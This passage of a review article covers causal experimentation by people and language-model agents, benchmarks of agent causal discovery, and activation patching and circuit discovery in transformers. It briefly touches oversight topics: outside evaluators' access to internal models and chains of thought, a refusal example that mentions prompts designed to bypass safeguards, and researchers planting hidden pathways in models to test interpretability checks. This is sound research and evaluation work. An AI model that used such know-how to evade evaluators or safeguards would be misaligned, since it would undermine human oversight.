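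Experimenters often can't see which variables an intervention changed directly. One clue is which variables' mechanisms changed. If an intervention directly changes only X in the chain X→Y→Z, the distributions of all three variables may shift, but Y still depends on X in the same way, and Z on Y. This reasoning requires the graph, which is what the experimenter is trying to learn. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) describes several methods for finding unknown targets, including UT-IGSP, which learns the targets and the graph together. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) also estimates both at once by choosing one graph for all the data and a set of targets for each experimental condition.

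Sometimes the data combine samples from different conditions without labels, for example when an edit succeeds in some cells and misses in others but nobody records which. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (2024) proves that, in linear-Gaussian systems, an algorithm can separate such a mixture into its component distributions, provided each intervention changes the system enough to be distinguishable. Smaller changes require more samples.

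## How people and language-model agents choose experiments

Finding the most informative experiment requires comparing what every candidate graph predicts for every possible intervention. People and language models acting as experimenters usually do something simpler.

### Discriminating and confirming

Suppose the only candidate causal graphs are Y←X→Z and X→Y→Z. All variables start switched off, and a cause always switches on its effects. If an experimenter switches on X, Y and Z come on under either graph, so the experimenter learns nothing about which is true. Switching on Y distinguishes the graphs, because Z then comes on only in the chain X→Y→Z.

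Activating X is tempting all the same, because it produces every effect that either graph predicts. Psychologists call this positive testing: choosing a test because a hypothesis predicts a visible result, whether or not its rivals predict the same one. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, turned the idea into a score for each intervention $a$:

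$$\text{PTS}(a) = \max_g \frac{\text{links downstream of } a \text{ in graph } g}{\text{all links in graph } g}.$$

X scores 1 because both of the chain's links are downstream of it, Y scores 1/2 because one is, and Z scores 0 because neither is. Expected information gain ranks them differently, with 1 bit for Y and 0 bits for X and Z.

In their first experiment, 105 people recruited online had to work out the wiring of simulated computer chips with three components each. For each chip, the screen showed two possible wiring diagrams. Participants turned on a component, saw which others came on, repeated this as often as they liked and then picked a diagram. Links worked only 80% of the time, so activating X in the example above would provide 0.12 bits instead of none, and activating Y would provide 0.61. A correct answer could earn a bonus of $1, minus 10 cents for each intervention.

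Participants picked the right diagram 87% of the time, after 1.56 interventions on average. A weighted mixture of positive testing and information gain fitted their choices well, while neither alone could explain the choices across all 27 pairs of diagrams. Many participants fell between the two strategies, and those who gave more weight to information gain were more accurate.

Participants lost little accuracy by using positive testing. According to a simulation, an ideal reasoner limited to one intervention would be right 85% of the time with positive testing and 92% with information gain. The second experiment therefore widened this gap for half of its 122 participants, who first practised on 20 chips for which the figures were 62% and 91%. The other half practised on chips for which they were 93% and 95%. Both groups then worked on the 20 problems from the first experiment. The group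 for whom positive testing had worked badly now relied more on information gain.

In the third experiment of *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), time pressure pushed people back towards positive testing. Positive testing therefore looks more like a shortcut than a fixed bias. People rely on it when thinking takes too much time or effort, and at least partly give it up when it stops working.

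In *Causal intervention strategies change across adolescence*, Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave 90 people aged 7 to 25 a set of 40 computer-chip puzzles and allowed one intervention per puzzle. Children gave less weight to information gain when choosing an intervention, and this weight rose through adolescence before levelling off. Older participants were also better at judging how strongly a result supported their answer, and people who judged this better chose more informative tests, even after adjusting for age. That makes sense, because an informative test is useful only to someone who can interpret the result.

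### Changing one working hypothesis a little at a time

The chip experiments showed participants both candidates. Without such help, the full calculation soon becomes too long to do mentally. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) considers systems in which an experimenter can fix each variable on, fix it off or leave it free. A free variable can end up on or off, so five variables allow $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations of intervention and result. There are 29,281 possible graphs, so the experimenter would have to weigh about 30 million cases before running a single experiment.

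Bramley and colleagues propose that people keep just one causal graph in mind and add, remove or reverse an arrow when new evidence arrives. On this account, people also choose experiments locally, to settle a doubt about one part of the graph rather than to reduce uncertainty about the whole. The proposal is called "Neurath's ship" after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time.

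This account explains two patterns that look contradictory. People change their graphs less from one judgement to the next than an ideal reasoner would. When they do change a graph, the new one fits the latest results well but often conflicts with earlier ones. Across three experiments, the model fitted participants best overall, but individuals varied a lot. A cruder rule, which draws an arrow from whatever the participant switched on to whatever then came on, was a strong competitor. In a chain X→Y→Z, this rule adds a false arrow from X to Z, a mistake that language-model agents also make.

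### One variable at a time or half at once

Schools teach pupils to change one variable at a time and hold the others constant. This control-of-variables strategy is part of national standards for science education in the United States. The strategy makes results easy to interpret, but Coenen, Bramley and colleagues (2017), in *Beliefs about sparsity affect causal experimentation*, show that it can waste many experiments.

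Their example is a fuse box with 20 unlabelled switches, one of which controls the bedroom fan. Trying the switches one by one takes 10.45 tests on average. Turning on half of them shows which half contains the fan's switch, and repeating this within that half finds it in 4.4 tests on average.

Halving works because few switches matter. Consider a box with six switches and a light that comes on if at least one working switch is on. The expected information from the first test depends on how many switches work:

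| Switches turned on | One switch works | One switch is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 2 | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1 bit | 0 |

If only one switch is broken, turning on any two together will light the bulb because at least one of them works, so the experimenter learns nothing. The best number to test together falls quickly as the number of causes (working switches) rises. With 20 switches, the most informative first test is to turn on ten if one switch works, six if two work and two if five work.

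Adults are quite good at adapting their tests to how many of the possible causes work. Coenen and colleagues gave 30 people a wooden box with six switches and charged them 50 cents per test. When only one switch was broken, 14 out of 15 people tested one switch at a time. When only one switch worked, four out of 15 did, and everyone who consistently tested several at once turned on exactly half the switches. The four who tested one at a time would have saved little by halving, which takes only two-thirds of a test less on average with six switches. In an online version with 120 people and between four and 20 switches, one-at-a-time testing became less common as the number of switches grew, but only when a single switch worked.

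Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, gave a similar box to 104 children in museums. These are the shares who turned on several switches in their first test:

| Age | One switch works | One switch is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 38% | 21% |
| 10 to 13 | 61% | 39% |

Both age groups tested several switches at once more often when that was the better strategy. Bramley and colleagues argue that children who fail school tests of controlling variables may expect most variables not to matter, which would make testing several together sensible. The results only partly support this. Although the experimenters had told the children how many switches worked, 39% of the older children began with a test that could not reveal anything about the broken switch. Using the strategy well also takes skill. Among children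 who consistently tested several switches at once, 17 of the 19 older ones found the right switch, compared with three of the seven younger ones.

### When an effect needs two causes

Testing one variable at a time can also fail when causes work only in combination. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* (Jiang and Lucas, 2024) gives the example of a lamp that needs two good batteries. A single battery never lights it, so testing batteries one at a time doesn't show which are good. People tend to assume at first that one cause is enough, but according to earlier studies reviewed in the paper, both children and adults can learn otherwise and apply the lesson to new tasks.

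Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on the same problem in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. A machine responds to some subset of four objects. Under an OR rule, any one object in the subset switches the machine on, while under an AND rule they must all be present. The 16 possible subsets and two rules give 32 hypotheses.

Earlier studies had shown adults a fixed set of demonstrations and found them poor at AND rules. Samiei and colleagues let 102 adults choose their own tests, while another 102 each watched the tests and results of one person in the first group. Under the AND rule, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference must come from choosing. People in a third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests,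 and only 12% identified the right objects, so planning tests was not enough without seeing their results.

Six language models, all available in 2025, also chose their own tests. The table gives the share of attempts that got both the objects and the rule right:

| Experimenter | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
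| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse on AND rules, as people did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same tendency in earlier work, where language-model agents reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules, like adults and unlike young children.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models search less efficiently than the best people, but this "top" group consists of only six people per rule, chosen for high performance. Adults who solved an AND problem took 11.2 tests on average, while GPT-5 took 10.4 when it succeeded. GPT-5 was also more accurate than the average adult, although it took about twice as long over each test (41 seconds against 20).

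Models don't share every human bias. In the earlier example of the car that fails to start, finding the tank empty makes a flat battery less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate of that probability too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models lower it more than people do. That study measured how models reason about a graph they already know, which is a different skill from choosing experiments.

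### Confirmation bias in language models

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule allowed any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses that the numbers must go up by two will hear "yes" for every triple that fits the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess but also gets a "yes", would show that the guess is too narrow.

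Six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one. Before that, they had tried 1.79 number sequences that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 among the others. Positive tests, which do fit the guess, can still be useful. If the guess were "numbers that go up by two" and the true rule were "even numbers that go up by two", testing 3, 5, 7 would refute the guess. But positive tests can't reveal the error when the true rule is broader than the guess, as in Wason's task.

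In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the task with mostly broad rules and 45 turns per game. They tested eleven setups using models from 2024 and 2025, including some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every setup, the model ran more tests that agreed with its guess than tests that contradicted it. Setups with relatively more contradicting tests tended to have higher success rates.

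That correlation leaves a lot unexplained. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Something other than reduced bias must have produced the gain.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first is an instruction to take a property of the previous triple and try the opposite. The second is an instruction to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so a triple that gets a "no" is an example of the second rule. Together, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six setups with reasoning. In the five setups without reasoning, the first prompt raised success from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. They also trained models to imitate the prompted behaviour, and these models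 also did better in a game like Samiei's without being given the prompt.

### Recovering a whole graph

In these games the models look for a single rule. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) set the harder task of finding every arrow among four to seven variables. The effects are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes. The agent receives 15 to 50 passive samples and can then make a few hard interventions, each returning 10 to 25 samples. The budget is the smallest number of interventions that could identify the graph, plus up to two more.

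The main score combines precision $P$, the share of submitted arrows that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true arrows that the agent found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Deb and colleagues compared two language models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a classical method. The classical method runs the PC algorithm, which builds an essential graph from independence tests, and then repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most undirected edges. If an intervention moves a neighbour's average by more than 0.5, the method points the arrow to that neighbour.

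| Method | $F_1$ with passive data only | $F_1$ with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with greedy choice of targets | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs, no data | 23.6% | – |

GPT-5.4 did no better than random graphs. Interventions tripled the score of the classical method, which leaves edges undirected when passive data can't determine their direction, but they did not help the language models. Sonnet's average score was lower with interventions than without at five of the six difficulty levels.

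These results are weaker evidence against Sonnet than they appear. Each level had only eight graphs, and at the two levels where Deb and colleagues tested Sonnet's decline, it could be due to chance. The graphs were also dense, with arrows joining 43% to 83% of all pairs of variables, so random guessing scored well. On sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. Sonnet beat the classical method at the two levels with the least data (36.9% against 30.7%, and 31.9% against 15.2%), where independence tests are unreliable. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a check on the benchmark and plan a recalibrated version.

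They also report that the classical method is cautious and usually right, with a precision of 66.9%, while Sonnet draws more wrong arrows, with a precision of 35%. These figures are probably inflated, because random graphs also have a reported precision of 35%, although a randomly drawn arrow is right only 29% of the time on average. Counting an answer with no arrows as 100% precise would explain the difference, and would favour any method that often leaves edges undirected.

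A correct prediction is weaker evidence that an agent understands a system than a correct causal graph is. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to predict the resonance frequency of a simulated crystal after studying others that follow the same equations. The interventions are soft and shift a property's baseline. With six variables and only passive data, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its $F_1$ for the graph was 0.47. With a mixture of passive data and interventions, its accuracy fell to 80% and its $F_1$ rose to 0.80. An agent can fit the equation for frequency without knowing how the other properties affect each other.

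Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini a ready-made series of informative interventions instead of letting it choose. On four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The decline in its graphs resembles the disadvantage of people who watched someone else's tests, though the comparison is looser because the ready-made interventions differed from those the model would have chosen.

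### Why agents fail

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a theoretical explanation. They treat a trained language model as a function that scores answers by their similarity to what it has learned. If two answers about the same data have a similarity of at least $1-\delta$, their scores can differ by at most

$$B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta},$$

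where $B$ limits the size of the model's learned weights and $\kappa$ the size of its representations. As the number of variables $d$ grows, the descriptions of two rival graphs can become almost identical. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that $\delta$ shrinks like $1/d^2$, so the largest possible difference in scores shrinks like $1/d$.

The bound is sound, but it matters only if $B$ stays fixed and training barely changes the model's internal representations, which is a strong assumption for large models. Their leading example also doesn't fit. They describe the chain X→Y→Z and the fork X←Y→Z as distinguishable in principle from passive data, but the two are Markov equivalent, so no predictor could separate them without an experiment.

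Their remedy is to have a separate program choose the question. The language model proposes candidate graphs, and the program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, such as "does Z change if we set X?" The model answers, and the program updates the probability of each graph. But nobody runs an experiment, so the model has to answer from the same passive description, which can't settle the question when the candidates are equivalent.

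Roy and Parbhoo claim that this procedure finds the right graph among $n$ candidates within

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log n}{\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}} \right\rceil$$

questions, with probability at least $1-n\eta^T$, where $\eta$ is the chance of a wrong answer and $T$ the number of questions. This can't be right in general. With 16 candidates and answers that are 99% reliable, the formula gives one question and a success rate of at least 84%, but a single yes-or-no answer can't pick out one graph from 16. Their largest test is no more convincing. Every correct answer in it is "no", so a program that always rejected the claim would get a perfect score.

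*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by observing what agents do in 3,802 trials with 13 models from 2026. The agent has a fixed budget for passive samples and experiments, and must find the direct causes of an outcome Y and the size of each effect. Suppose A affects Y only through B. Changing A then changes Y, so A looks like a direct cause. The school rule about controlling variables is right for this case, because if the agent holds B fixed while changing A, Y no longer responds.

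Liu and colleagues tested interpretation separately from experiment design by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data for 15 graphs. It found exactly the right causes for 14 graphs when the data came from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but for only nine when the experiments let the other variables respond. In another test, the model was given the true graph and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

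Across all scored trials, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to how the agent designed its experiments rather than how it read the results. Most often the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without holding others fixed, or had taken too few samples. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the classification considers only interventions, so a variable still counts as never tested when the agent misreads a pattern in passive data. But the experiment with ready-made data supports the same conclusion without relying on this classification.

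### What helps

Agents often stop too soon. In *CausaLab*, both successful and failed runs used only about half of the interventions allowed. The failed runs typically ended with a graph and equations that contradicted measurements the agent already had. When Yang and colleagues added a step for the agent to check its answer against its own data before submitting, correct predictions on four variables rose from 48% to 60%.

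With a larger budget, agents run more tests, but the tests are not better controlled. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the budget by 125, exact answers rose from 17% to 78%. The share of errors caused by never testing a variable fell from 90% to zero, but the share caused by testing a variable without controlling the others rose from 6% to 81%. Even with the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of trials.

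Agents did even better with basic statistical tools at the original budget, because they could learn more from passive samples, which use little of the budget. In Deb and colleagues' benchmark, similar tools lowered both models' scores when interventions were allowed, to 28.0% for Sonnet and 18.8% for GPT-5.4, because the models ran more statistical tests and made fewer interventions. The results may differ because the tasks do. Someone who knows which variable is the outcome can often find its direct causes by regression, but regression doesn't reveal the direction of every arrow in a graph.

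Two other changes led agents to run more controlled experiments. Limiting how many samples an agent could take at once raised the share of exact answers from 21% to 64%, and the share of trials with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven samples, close to the 6.6 that an adequate test needed. The other change was to give agents a written five-step procedure. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per trial, and gave exact answers 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

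GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship until mid-November 2026, ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the exact causes every time. Two other models also ran them unprompted but did so on only 60% and 53% of the graphs, so running controlled experiments isn't enough on its own. A model's price or size was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In one comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, reached 93% and beat every larger "pro" model. Small differences mean little because these comparisons used only 15 graphs, so a single graph changes a score by almost seven percentage points.

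The task doesn't require a language model. Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed procedure that screens the variables with passive data, runs one controlled experiment for each, and applies a standard significance test, corrected for the number of variables. It found the exact causes in 299 of 300 trials with the default budget.

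## Interventions inside a neural network

An experimenter with full access to a neural network can read and overwrite any value it computes. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights are public, but they depend on the developer for access to the leading companies' unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, argued in May that evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals. By November, Anthropic had announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI had announced agreements with assessors from four outside organisations.

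### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. These lists make up the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

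where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer. The attention module, Attn, consists of several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, called a logit.

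An experimenter can overwrite the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one head or MLP, or a single neuron. They can also target a feature, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept and may involve many neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such experiments, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information can still travel past a changed component.

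### One activation patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use two prompts about landmarks to explain activation patching:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the contrasting run (usually called the corrupted run), the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
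3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers work with the changed value.
4. The experimenter scores how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common score uses the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Rome)}$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrasting}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrasting}}}.$$

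If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the contrasting run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

Probabilities are a less reliable score than the logit difference. A component that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" can raise its probability from 27% to 73% in one case but only from 0.2% to 1.5% in another. The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The contrasting run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model can shrink that lead and look like a partial success. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

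### Noising and denoising

The patch above is an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into the contrasting run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising puts a contrasting activation into the clean run to test whether the component's clean activation is necessary for that answer.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the output is 1 if the model gives the clean answer and 0 if it does not:

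| Rest of the network | Component | Output if both are needed (AND) | Output if either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| clean | contrasting | 0 | 1 |
| contrasting | clean | 0 | 1 |
| contrasting | contrasting | 0 | 0 |

Noising moves from the first row to the second, so it detects the component only in the AND case. Denoising moves from the fourth row to the third, so it detects the component only in the OR case.

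A successful denoising patch also doesn't show that the component produces the behavior on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. Noising detects both the head and the neuron.

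Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the choice between noising and denoising matters. They define the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which is 1 in the AND case above and −1 in the OR case. Their main example is a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head that copies the correct name to the output has a denoising effect of 2.58 on the logit difference, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect is 0.29, the twelfth largest.

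The interaction is provably no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the information that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the response of the later layers curves. If the contrasting prompt only swaps the names, noising and denoising rank the attention heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. If it uses three different names, so that none is repeated, the correlation falls to 0.51, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Experimenters who report only one kind of patch should therefore say which kind they used.

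### What to put in place of an activation

Noising takes its replacement from a contrasting prompt, but an experimenter can also ablate a component by setting it to zero or to its average. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones, equally often, and later layers subtract 10 before using it. For a sentence with a singular subject, the possible replacements test different things:

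| Replacement | Value | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the model need anything from this neuron, including its constant part? |
| Average | 10 | Does the model need this neuron's information about number? |
| Activation from a plural sentence | 11 | Does this neuron make the model treat the subject as plural? |

Zeroing the neuron gives later layers −10 where they normally receive −1 or 1, which could disrupt behaviour unrelated to grammatical number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is usually less disruptive, but here no sentence produces the average either.

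Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needs, or "spoof" the later layers by inserting false or contradictory information. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they use gradient descent to search for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

On the task with Mary and John, for the median component, this optimal constant caused 11% as much loss as zeroing, 18% as much as inserting the activation from a random other input, and 33% as much as inserting the average activation. At least 89% of the component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero rather than from missing information. Activations from a matched contrasting prompt came much closer to the optimum, with the optimal constant causing 89% as much loss. But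 matched prompts are hard to write for many behaviours, and finding an optimal constant for every component takes extra computation.

### What the contrasting prompt decides

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show how changing one prompt changes the question:

| Clean prompt | Contrasting prompt | What the patches locate |
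|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | where the model determines which fact to recall |

None of these patches would reveal a component that does the same thing for both prompts. A model answering a multiple-choice question has to deal with both the correct answer's symbol and its content, so *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one contrasting prompt that changes the symbol and another that changes the content.

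The choice of contrasting prompt can hide an important part of a circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads help detect that "John" appears twice. If the contrasting prompt has three different names, noising ranks one of these heads second out of 144. If the prompt only swaps the names, one name still appears twice, and the same head falls out of the top 26. The smaller change brings noising and denoising into agreement but makes this part of the circuit hard to see. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring what a component does, and prompts that vary everything relevant when testing a finished explanation.

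Published results are hard to compare because studies define ablations differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of the patch. No two of the circuit studies it compares make the same six choices.

Instead of writing a contrasting prompt, some researchers have added random noise to the model's representation of the key words. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLPs in GPT-2 XL to locate factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped landmark. In the task with two names, noise also made a normally helpful head look harmful. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states where its usual mechanisms break down.

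### States the network never reaches by itself

Patches between ordinary prompts can create unnatural states too. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that exhaustively patching individual coordinates produces unnatural states for almost any shape of natural region. They also find such states in practice with three common kinds of intervention.

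An unnatural state can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 1 to 50 has no effect on them. It is a problem when it activates a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "A" if at least one of three units is active, and "B" otherwise. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes to the internal state:

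| Internal state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first example, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second example, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention produces the intended answer in both examples, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Anyone who looked only at the answers would mistake this result for evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

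One remedy is to keep patched states close to natural ones. For interventions found by gradient descent, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without making the intervention less accurate. They concede that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. Another option is to warn the user. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a "divergence-aware" patching tool and advises users to consult the tool's results when they interpret zero ablations.

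Distance from the nearest natural state is a poor warning sign that an intervention succeeded through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off shows which successful interventions relied on them. Liu and Chen compared these successes with genuine ones in a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". The successes that relied on a planted pathway were farther from the nearest natural state in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of pathway, while guessing would give 50%.

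Liu and Chen's test restricts each neuron after the patch to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of that answer's lead disappears. When the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, the test picked out the success that came from the wrong mechanism in 82% to 100% of comparisons. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check because the test is designed to detect such neurons. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so in 39% to 70% of comparisons in the three larger models. A refined version did better in most cases but still failed on the "he" or "she" task in one of these models.

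In models without planted pathways, successful patches of a full activation did not rely heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural.

Interventions found by gradient descent need more caution. On the "he" or "she" task, when planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

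### How the problem differs from causal discovery

Most methods in earlier sections search for edges and their directions. A network's wiring already determines both, so Meek's rules and separating systems have no edges left to direct. Identical runs give identical results, so extra samples have to come from new prompts. Small differences between machines can still affect results when the intervention comes from an optimisation. When Liu and Chen repeated one experiment on a different graphics processor, some detection scores changed by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

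Researchers still have to find out which components matter for a behaviour, how they combine and which higher-level description of them is right. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately is easy, but it can miss the effects of redundant heads, and there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of heads, too many to test.

Equivalence classes also arise here, as sets of explanations that fit the same experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*. If overwriting one layer's activations makes a model refuse more often, the experimenter has shown that this intervention changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to bypass the model's safeguards.

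*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence before researchers accept a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

Even a circuit that reproduces the behaviour well may be one of many. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, even when repeated searches used equally common tokens. But connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.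 Different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the experimenter also tests each circuit on the other's inputs.

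## Which components to test first

Exact activation patching takes one run of the network for each component on each prompt. Testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs, which is manageable. But Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, has more than 79,000 connections between its components (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). Testing each connection on 100 prompts would take more than 7.9 million runs.

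Gemma-2-9B has even more neurons to test, with 14,336 in each of its 42 layers. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) took 53 seconds on one graphics processor to patch every neuron in a layer for one factual prompt. At that rate, patching all the layers for 100 prompts would take 62 hours, and the results would cover only one behaviour. Estimating the same effects from gradients took 0.28 seconds per layer, so most methods now start with estimates and use exact patches only for a few components.

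### Pruning backwards from the output

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to automate the search for circuits. It starts with every connection intact and works from the output back towards the input:

1. For each connection into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from the contrasting prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move.
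3. If they move by less than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place for good. Otherwise, restore the original value.

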